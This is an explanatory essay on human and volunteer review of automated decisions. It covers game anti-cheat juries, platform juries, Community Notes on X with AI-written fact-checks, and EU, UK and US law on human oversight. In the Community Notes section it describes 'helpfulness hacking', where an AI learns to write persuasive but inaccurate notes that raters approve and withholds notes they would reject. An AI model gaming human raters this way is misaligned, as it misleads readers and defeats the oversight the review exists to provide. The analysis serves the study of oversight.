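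Even if HestiaNet was accurate, it weakened the reason for having a jury. VACnet learned from verdicts that were supposed to come from people, but some now came from another program trained on earlier cases. One such juror has little effect in a large pool. But if three members of a five-person panel used the same program, they would always vote alike and decide every case, so the panel would be no more accurate than the program.

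### From judging players to labelling clips

Valve released Counter-Strike 2 without Overwatch in 2023. It brought back a version in April 2024, but only for what its release notes called "trusted partners". In August 2026 it began letting a limited number of ordinary players take part again, according to *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026). These players still judge suspicious moments, but their verdicts mainly serve to train VACnet and don't directly affect the suspect.

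The Hungarian magazine PC Guru reports in *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) that Valve calls the new version of Overwatch the VACNet Labeling System. Volunteers no longer watch long stretches of a match. Instead, they answer four questions about scenes the system flags as suspicious. They look for help with aiming, wallhacks, scripts that automate jumping, and signs that a bot is playing.

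Short clips take less time to review and may be easier to judge consistently, but they can leave out context, such as a teammate's warning a minute earlier that explains why the player was aiming at a wall. If volunteers see only cases the software has flagged, they can correct its false alarms but can't identify the cheaters it misses.

Under the old system, a careful juror could help save an innocent player from a ban, but a juror in the new one can only make similar mistakes less likely in future. The software also seems to have gained authority. Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system* reports that the game's ban notices have begun to name VACnet.

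Valve's older automated system, VAC, has made mistakes that no jury reviewed. In December 2025 and January 2026 Valve reversed a small number of wrong VAC bans. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that the players banned in January included a designer of a map that Valve had just added to the game. Volunteers watching that designer play might have seen nothing suspicious, which would at least have been a reason to review the ban.

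### Chinese platforms and Wikipedia

Chinese platforms have used volunteer juries for more ordinary disputes. Users of the social network Weibo have voted on complaints about other users' posts, and users of Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, vote on disputes between buyers and sellers. Like Meituan's jurors, who rule on disputed restaurant reviews, these volunteers judge fellow users or businesses, not software.

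These disputes differ from a cheating case because they have two parties, and one of them loses whichever way the jury votes. A Counter-Strike juror who is unsure can naturally default to acquitting the suspect, but a Xianyu juror who can't tell whether a phone was already broken when the seller posted it has no such default. Jurors may also identify with one side. Meituan's jurors are customers themselves, so they may sympathize more easily with a customer whose dinner arrived cold than with a restaurant that received an unfair review.

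Volunteers on the English Wikipedia review the work of ClueBot NG, a program that reverts edits it classifies as likely vandalism. The program was trained on edits that people had labelled, and it acts without prior human approval. Any editor can then undo any of its reverts, and people can report its mistakes for other volunteers to examine.

The job suits non-experts fairly well. A reviewer can see exactly what the edit changed, and often needs no special knowledge to tell an insult from a corrected date. Mistakes are also easy to undo, because Wikipedia keeps every version of a page and anyone can restore an earlier one. But the program's wrong decisions may still go unnoticed, because a newcomer whose first edit disappears within seconds may simply leave, and an obscure page may have no other readers who care.

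### Would another jury reach the same verdict?

When there is no agreed right answer, one can still check whether a jury is consistent. If the same jurors would punish one player and pardon a similar player a few days later, at least one of the two has reason to complain.

In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested whether online juries are consistent by bringing the same jurors together again for similar cases. They changed the participants' displayed names so that jurors wouldn't realise they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and colleagues had expected early remarks to push the discussions in different directions.

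This is only partly reassuring, because some of the consistency came from polarisation, in which discussion hardened the view that most jurors held at the start. A jury can therefore be consistent because it makes the same mistake with growing confidence. Hu and colleagues also found that pooling people's views without discussion made decisions less consistent. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes their conclusion that trust in groups is well founded "only when they deliberate", which the Tribunal did not let its jurors do.

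A platform also needs different juries to agree, since similar cases rarely go to the same people. How often they agree depends mostly on the size of the juries and how evenly potential jurors are split. If 70% of all potential jurors would punish a certain player, two random jurors would agree 58% of the time, and two random juries of five would reach the same verdict 73% of the time. Two juries of 71, roughly the Tribunal's average by the lower estimate, would almost always agree. But if only 52% of potential jurors favoured punishment, even juries of that size would agree just 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

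This is a problem for Blackburn and Kwak's suggestion that software handle clear cases and people handle borderline ones. That division saves the most work, but it leaves volunteers with the cases on which a second jury would be most likely to disagree. The platform could respond to a narrow majority with a milder penalty or a second review.

Professionals aren't necessarily consistent either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared judges' decisions in similar cases. Most judges decided two similar cases the same way between 60% and 80% of the time, but when the cases went to different judges, the decisions matched only about half the time. Some of these differences may have been justified, since similar cases are not identical. But it would be unfair to expect volunteers to be perfectly consistent when judges aren't.

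### Choosing, rewarding and checking the jurors

The schemes differ in ways that probably affect their verdicts more than the jurors' lack of training does.

| Scheme | Whom or what volunteers judged | Who could judge | What could sway them | Reward | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | Fellow players | Players in the same region | Accusers' comments | Points for joining the majority, later only a score and rank | Staff agreed in about 80% of cases |
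| Overwatch, 2018 | Players reported by others or flagged by VACnet | Experienced players | Knowing that someone or something suspected the player | Experience points for accurate verdicts | No published error rates |
| Meituan | Customers' reviews | Users who got through five practice cases | The parties' tone, or a funny comment | Coupons at most | Practice cases before joining |
| Wikipedia | ClueBot NG's reverts | Any editor | Seeing the program's decision first | None | Public page history |

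Volunteer judges are not a random sample of their community. Players who have suffered a lot of abuse may be more eager to serve on a Tribunal and stricter than most. Requiring experience can improve judgements of fact, since veterans know what skilled aiming looks like, but it excludes newcomers, who may see a rude remark differently. Choosing jurors at random from all active players would help, though many would probably ignore the invitation.

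Rewarding jurors for voting with the majority gives them a reason to predict other jurors' votes. Suppose a Tribunal juror thinks a player is innocent but expects 70% of the others to vote for punishment. The juror is more likely to earn the points by voting to punish. If many jurors reason this way, the majority vote reflects what jurors expect others to think, and their "accuracy" scores rise without any improvement in the verdicts.

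Such rewards also encourage jurors to vote without reading the cases. If 80% of cases end in punishment, a juror who always votes to punish will be "correct" 80% of the time. Riot's minimum time and daily limit reduced how much a juror could gain by rushing. Two cents a vote probably tempted few people, but some may have cared about the ranking, which Riot introduced to encourage participation.

Scoring jurors on cases with known answers would avoid both problems, which is feasible for cheating but much harder for abusive language. Riot could have scored jurors against its staff's verdicts, but that would have given jurors a reason to predict those verdicts, and Riot would have lost the independent view of its players' norms that the jury was supposed to provide.

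## Can volunteers keep up with fact-checks written by AI?

In June 2026, a single AI system wrote the fact-checks that received more than a fifth of volunteers' ratings on the social network X. The volunteer programme, Community Notes, began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who finds a post misleading proposes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have since adopted similar systems.

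Notes written by AI follow the same path. They stay hidden from ordinary users unless volunteers approve them, so the volunteers' review is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

### How X scores a note

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal by academics and X staff to let AI write notes, give the core of the scoring model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

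A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. In the formula, μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and i_n is the note's helpfulness, which alone is used as its score. Software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without asking anyone about politics, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these viewpoints closely match left and right.

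Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. The same 100 people rate two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from 90 left-leaning raters | 100% | 80% |
| Helpful ratings from 10 right-leaning raters | 0% | 80% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
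| Note's helpfulness (i_n) | 0 | 0.3 |

Viewpoint alone explains note A's ratings, since the formula predicts 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the left and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the right without any contribution from helpfulness. Note B has fewer supporters but a higher score. If the threshold were 0.2, X would show B but not A, whereas a majority vote would favour A.

The real model also pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, which matters most when there are few ratings. If this were equivalent to adding five average ratings, a note that deserved a score of 0.5 would get 0.25 after five real ratings and 0.45 after 45. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it. Until raters reach a consensus either way, its status is "needs more ratings", and most notes never leave that status.

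### Letting AI writers in

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, and also run the largest AI writer, the Community Writer.

A new AI writer has to pass three tests on its latest 50 notes before volunteers see any of them. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. In the last test, a model trained on volunteers' past ratings predicts whether people will find each note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that volunteers approved, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

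None of these tests checks whether a note is true. They also seem fairly easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that started, only five failed the prediction test. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 passed and published notes.

After that, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its net approval rate. X calculates this by subtracting the number of notes volunteers rejected from the number they approved and dividing by the total, leaving out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 40 approved notes, 10 rejected and 150 undecided has a net approval rate of 15% and may publish 200 notes a day. At 10% the quota is 50, and at 20% it reaches its maximum of 500. Human writers don't face this test, and few would do well on it. Volunteers approve 10.4% of their notes and reject 9.0%, a net rate of 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer about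 five notes a day.

The Community Writer also withdraws its own weak notes. It checks the ratings every minute and uses a statistical model to predict whether each note will succeed. It can delete a note after five ratings, or after three if the model's confidence is very high. This spares later raters from reading notes that would probably fail, but gives the first few raters much more influence than later ones.

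### Do volunteers prefer the AI's notes?

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, but received only 22% of the ratings. For each rating received, it therefore produced nearly four times as many shown notes as all the other writers, human and AI, combined.

Miller and colleagues have a stake in that result because they run both the AI writer and the system that judges its notes. But the ratings are public, and an outside analysis of earlier data is consistent with their result. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, examined about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Each shown note took 304 ratings if an AI wrote it and 908 if a person did.

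Some of this efficiency comes from how AI writers choose posts. They mostly work from lists of posts on which users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot Grok whether something is true. The Community Writer also uses another model to pick the posts most likely to get an approved note. Human writers can choose any post, including those that hardly anyone reads.

Li and Bakker avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026 they ran their own AI writer, which used Grok to search for evidence and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether to write a note and, if so, to draft it. It published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. X showed a larger share of the human notes, 18.02% compared with 13.07% of the AI's. The human rate is about twice what Purnell found for all human notes in an overlapping period, which suggests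 that much of the AI writers' lead in the overall statistics comes from the posts they write about.

The AI's notes were at a disadvantage because they arrived late. Li and Bakker's AI writer could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the scoring model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22.

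To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. Based on these smaller sets of ratings, X would have shown 2.40% of the AI's notes and 1.89% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, higher for the AI note 15.8% of the time, and higher for the human note 13.2% of the time.

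Volunteers liked this AI's notes slightly better than notes written by people, even though X labels AI notes as such. But in Li and Bakker's model, an AI note gained about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among left-leaning and neutral raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Extra approval from one side helps a note less, because the scoring model attributes part of it to the raters' viewpoint.

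It is harder to tell whether AI notes add to human ones or replace them. Miller and colleagues call them additive. Of the posts with a shown note, 42% had proposals only from AI and 30% only from people. But some of those AI-only posts might have attracted a human note if the AI hadn't been there first. Purnell has better evidence that AI notes are additive, because people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while the AI writers went from 93 to around 8,000. But that was before AI notes became as common as they were in June, and volunteers were already leaving for other reasons. According to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, only 29% of people who started writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later.

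### Volunteers as editors

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let volunteers do more than accept or reject an AI-written fact-check. Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then publish a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

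About 40% of the suggestions challenged a factual claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all. Grok acted most often on criticism of its sources (37.7% of the time) and on editorial suggestions (31.3%). It almost never acted on personal value judgements (1.2%) or on objections to AI writing notes (4%). This seems sensible for suggestions about facts, but a volunteer who thinks AI shouldn't write notes is unlikely to change anything by telling the AI so.

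The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues take this as evidence that volunteers' feedback makes the notes better. But some of the improvement probably comes from chance. The system replaces badly rated notes more readily, and some of those will have scored badly only because their early raters were unusually harsh. Their scores would tend to rise with the next set of raters even if Grok changed nothing.

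Few people saw Collaborative Notes. Only 1.8% of them reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number a note needs before X will show it. Raters also drop out with each revision. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second, and 22% returned to rate the fifth.

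The raters who did take part were more experienced and more politically polarised than those who rate other notes. Suggestions from strongly partisan raters were associated with smaller improvements. Even so, 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other note, so some of the 1.8% reached readers who would otherwise have seen no correction.

### The shortage of ratings

AI has made notes cheap to write but not to rate. Purnell assumes that a careful rating takes a minute and a half. On that assumption, volunteers spent about 840,000 hours on ratings in seven months, and X showed about 41,000 notes as a result, or one for every 20 hours of volunteers' time. (AI notes took under eight hours each and human notes nearly 23.)

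Even after this much work, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes in Purnell's data still needed more ratings. The problem is much older than the AI writers. Fortune (2025) reported a study of all 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025, which found that more than 90% were never published.

More raters would help with only some of the undecided notes. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026, while the other 46% had enough ratings but no consensus. Lack of agreement was the bigger problem among the AI notes that Purnell studied. About 7,000 of the 22,500 undecided notes lacked ratings, and a filter had blocked the rest because their support came mostly from one political side.

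Purnell estimates that if volunteers rated those 7,000 notes, X would show about 6,200 of them, and recommends sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that neglected notes would do as well as those that already have a verdict, but people may have skipped many of them because they were dull or unnecessary.

Raters often consider AI notes unnecessary. This was the most common complaint in Purnell's data, appearing in half of the unhelpful ratings for AI notes. In Li and Bakker's study, it was more common for AI notes than for human ones (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI writers tended to take jokes, satire and opinions literally. One note correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only making a joke. Volunteers still have to read the post and the note to see that the note is unnecessary, and Purnell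 estimates that they spent about 6,900 hours on such ratings.

Waiting for ratings also delays corrections until many readers have moved on. Among notes that got a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place. In emergencies the delay can be much longer. A study of false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), found that only 10% of a sample of widely shared claims got a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

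AI can shorten the delay before rating starts. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first in 60% of cases. But even a perfect note written by an AI one second after the post appeared would have to wait for volunteers to rate it.

Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes when the same claim appears again, so that one set of ratings covers many posts. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next. Both ideas would save a lot of work, but they would mean publishing text that volunteers had approved for a different post or in a different wording.

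### Writing for the raters

Another way to save ratings is to predict them, and the Community Writer does this at almost every stage. Its developers trained one of its two writing models on what volunteers had found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model, picks the one with the best predicted reception, and puts it through several filters, one of which predicts whether volunteers will approve it. After publication, the deletion model makes another prediction. VACnet, which learned from Counter-Strike jurors, similarly relied on prediction, but only to select cases for the jury, whereas the Community Writer also writes the notes that volunteers judge.

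An AI that learns to predict which notes volunteers will approve can raise its approval rate without making its published notes more accurate. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 notes, of which 100 are wrong. Volunteers approve all the correct notes but miss half of the wrong ones, so they approve 950 notes, 50 of them wrong. If the AI learns to predict their decisions perfectly and withholds the 50 notes they would have rejected, its approval rate rises from 95% to 100% and the volunteers have less to read, but X still shows the same 50 wrong notes.

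The problem gets worse if the AI also learns to write more notes like those 50. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking", and warn that an AI could learn to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that aren't accurate. This is a general problem with training AI on human approval. They expect the danger to grow as AI gets better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim. They still propose training AI writers on volunteers' ratings. A model would predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a note, calculate the note's likely i_n, and use that as the reward. This would discourage one-sided notes, but not mistakes that people on both sides fail to notice.

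The people who run the AI writers also have a lot of influence over what gets corrected. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described their operators as hobbyists and researchers. In October, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) said that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. X says its writer gets no special treatment, and it has published the code. Still, the programme was supposed to keep the company out of decisions about what to correct. Volunteers can reject any of X's notes but have much less say over which posts X writes about.

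### Does approval track accuracy?

The evidence that volunteers approve accurate notes is good, but most of it predates the AI writers. In a 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject because volunteers can look up plenty of authoritative sources. *Needs More Ratings* also cites research in which the conclusions of notes and professional fact-checkers matched far more often than they differed.

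The evidence on the accuracy of AI notes is indirect. Raters called them incorrect about as often as human notes, both in Purnell's data (31.9% and 31.6% of unhelpful ratings) and in Li and Bakker's. Li and Bakker also found that their AI cited somewhat more reliable sources. But a note with good sources can still be wrong, and raters can't report mistakes they miss. Miller, De, Purnell, and Li and Bakker all measured success mainly by what volunteers thought of the notes, so a note optimized to please raters would score well even if it were wrong.

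Approval can also fail by withholding true notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes included none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt. He received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* found 60 notes on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Of these notes, 51 correctly explained that the claim was false, including 13 from AI writers, but X showed none of them.

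These notes received plenty of ratings, but the two sides did not agree on them. The rule also stopped eight notes that defended the false claim and an early Collaborative Note in which the AI confirmed that the screenshot was real but missed that the claim was false. No false note appeared, but readers of those posts saw no correction either. A group of raters with a strong reason to believe a rumour can effectively veto any note against it, however good the evidence.

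People can also use this veto deliberately. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes an apparent coordinated effort to keep notes off 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and other Conservative accounts.

Raters call AI notes biased or argumentative less often than human ones, so AI writers might make deadlock less common. In Purnell's data, X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, though the choice of posts probably explains part of that gap. DiResta, who built an AI writer for election rumours, found that accurate, neutral wording didn't guarantee approval.

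The accuracy rate among shown notes can therefore be high even when the rate of missed corrections is very high. To measure both rates, fact-checkers would have to examine a random sample of AI notes, including those that volunteers rejected, those that never got enough ratings and those that the Community Writer deleted after three ratings.

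## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

X sets its own rules for who may rate a fact-check. A company that uses software to block drivers or refuse loans has less freedom, because laws in Europe and some American states require a person to take part in such decisions or be available afterwards. These laws mostly concern the reviewer's authority and knowledge, and none sets a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

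### When is a decision "solely automated"?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, its Article 22 covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly. Losing the income from driving is clearly significant. An organisation may make a decision covered by the article only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

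Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person also has at least the rights to obtain human intervention from the organisation, to express a point of view, and to contest the decision. In a survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

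Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions. If an employee properly examines every proposed block before it takes effect, the article doesn't apply, and the driver has no right under it to contest the block. In effect, the GDPR treats live review and appeal as substitutes, although the employee may never see the driver's photograph of the closed bridge.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone simply click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

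The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as an automated decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this and held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

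Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that Article 22 would be easy to circumvent if only the bank's final step counted. A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Frequent agreement with a score is good evidence that a bank depends on it, but doesn't show whether the bank's staff review the score carefully. Judging that requires looking at how reviewers handle the wrong decisions, and the same is true of the requests that Claude Code's users approved.

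The second important ruling concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer has a right to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). If a company considers part of that explanation a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

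Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the new text would let a company decide by software alone even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing article applies until they finish.

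### Uber's token review, and its missing one

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for a group of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its risk staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did.

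The Dutch data protection authority's later case against Uber was simpler because the authority found no human reviewer. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, such as by taking needless detours. It had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

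Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. Sterling reports that Uber also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by software alone.

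The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the maximum is 4%. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by 8 October 2026.

The authority found no human involvement, so the fine doesn't show how much would have been enough. In draft guidance from 2025, the authority wrote that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when a case requires it.

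### What reviewers must be able to do under the AI Act

The GDPR leaves the reviewer's abilities mostly to guidelines and courts. The EU's AI Act lists them. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, managing workers, scoring credit and deciding on public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

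- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The requirement about automation bias is probably the weakest. A supplier can meet it by warning reviewers that people tend to trust machines too much, but a warning may not improve their judgement. Most of the workers in Green and Chen's bail experiment would have done better by trusting the risk score more. Reviewers need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, which is harder to teach.

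Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have confirmed it separately. If each caught 60% of false matches independently, only 16% would get past both. In practice the share is probably higher, since two faces similar enough to fool the first person may also fool the second. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where it counts as disproportionate under the law.

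*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these rules, which do not apply yet, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that starts using hiring software before 2 December 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that software.

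Drivers have more immediate protection from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. It also protects reviewers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including overriding the software. The advisers in Polish employment offices whose managers discouraged overrides had formal authority to make them but no such protection.

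### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version, in force since February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

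The larger change in British law is that companies may now make most significant decisions by software alone. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. For other decisions, the company must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. With these safeguards, a company could block a driver instantly on Monday and have a person review the case on Thursday. EU law puts more weight on live review than British law, which relies more on review after the fact.

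California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, is meant to stop employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based on software output alone. It follows SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have required employers that relied mainly on software for such a decision to have a human reviewer gather and consider other relevant information.

That idea is promising because it covers what reviewers know as well as what they may do. A manager who sees only a score has little basis for disagreeing with it, whatever their formal powers. The call workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, had other information.

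Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 that would have given people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, starts in January 2027 and gives people meaningful human review after an unfavourable automated decision about matters such as a job or a loan, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable. Companies and applicants will probably disagree about how much expense is reasonable.

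### Could a volunteer do the job?

A trained volunteer with the power to change the outcome might qualify under some of these laws, but an untrained one almost certainly wouldn't. The AI Act requires reviewers to be "natural persons" but doesn't require them to be employees or members of a profession, so a company could in principle train experienced drivers and let them lift blocks. Completing five practice cases, as Meituan's jurors do, would hardly give them the necessary competence and training to decide who may work.

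The GDPR and its British counterpart require the organisation responsible for the data to provide the human intervention, so volunteers would probably have to act on the company's behalf, with its permission to see the driver's routes and payments. If the panel could only advise, someone at the company would still have to consider the case properly. The EU's separate rules on appeals against online moderation also call for supervision by qualified staff.

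By these standards, the Counter-Strike jurors of 2018, whose verdicts decided cases, were closer to legal reviewers than today's volunteers, who only label clips. (A ban from a game may not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.)

The law gives people without training a clearer role as the subjects of automated decisions than as reviewers. The blocked driver needs no qualification to present the photograph of the bridge and demand that somebody look at it.

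### Do these rules protect people or the system?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they required of people with the evidence on how people perform. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes, and their overrides often make decisions less accurate or less fair.

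Green argues that the rules, besides being ineffective, do harm by legitimising flawed systems. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that gets 20% of its decisions wrong. Critics object, and the agency promises that a caseworker will check every decision. If the caseworkers catch only 14% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, at least 17% of decisions are still wrong. Without the promise of review, the agency might have had to give up the software.

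The promise of human review also lets an agency blame the caseworker who approved a wrong decision, even though the agency bought the software and set the workload.

Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), from which Crootof and colleagues borrowed the term. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

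One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally did it. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots than on how automation had left them unprepared.

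Criminal law can produce the same result. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking away. American safety investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety practices, and found that the software had never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber had designed a job whose long, uneventful drives made inattention likely.

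Data protection law is less open to this criticism. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not an employee, and the AI Act's duties fall on the companies that supply and use a system, not on the individual reviewer. Inside a company, a manager can still blame the reviewer who approved the decision.

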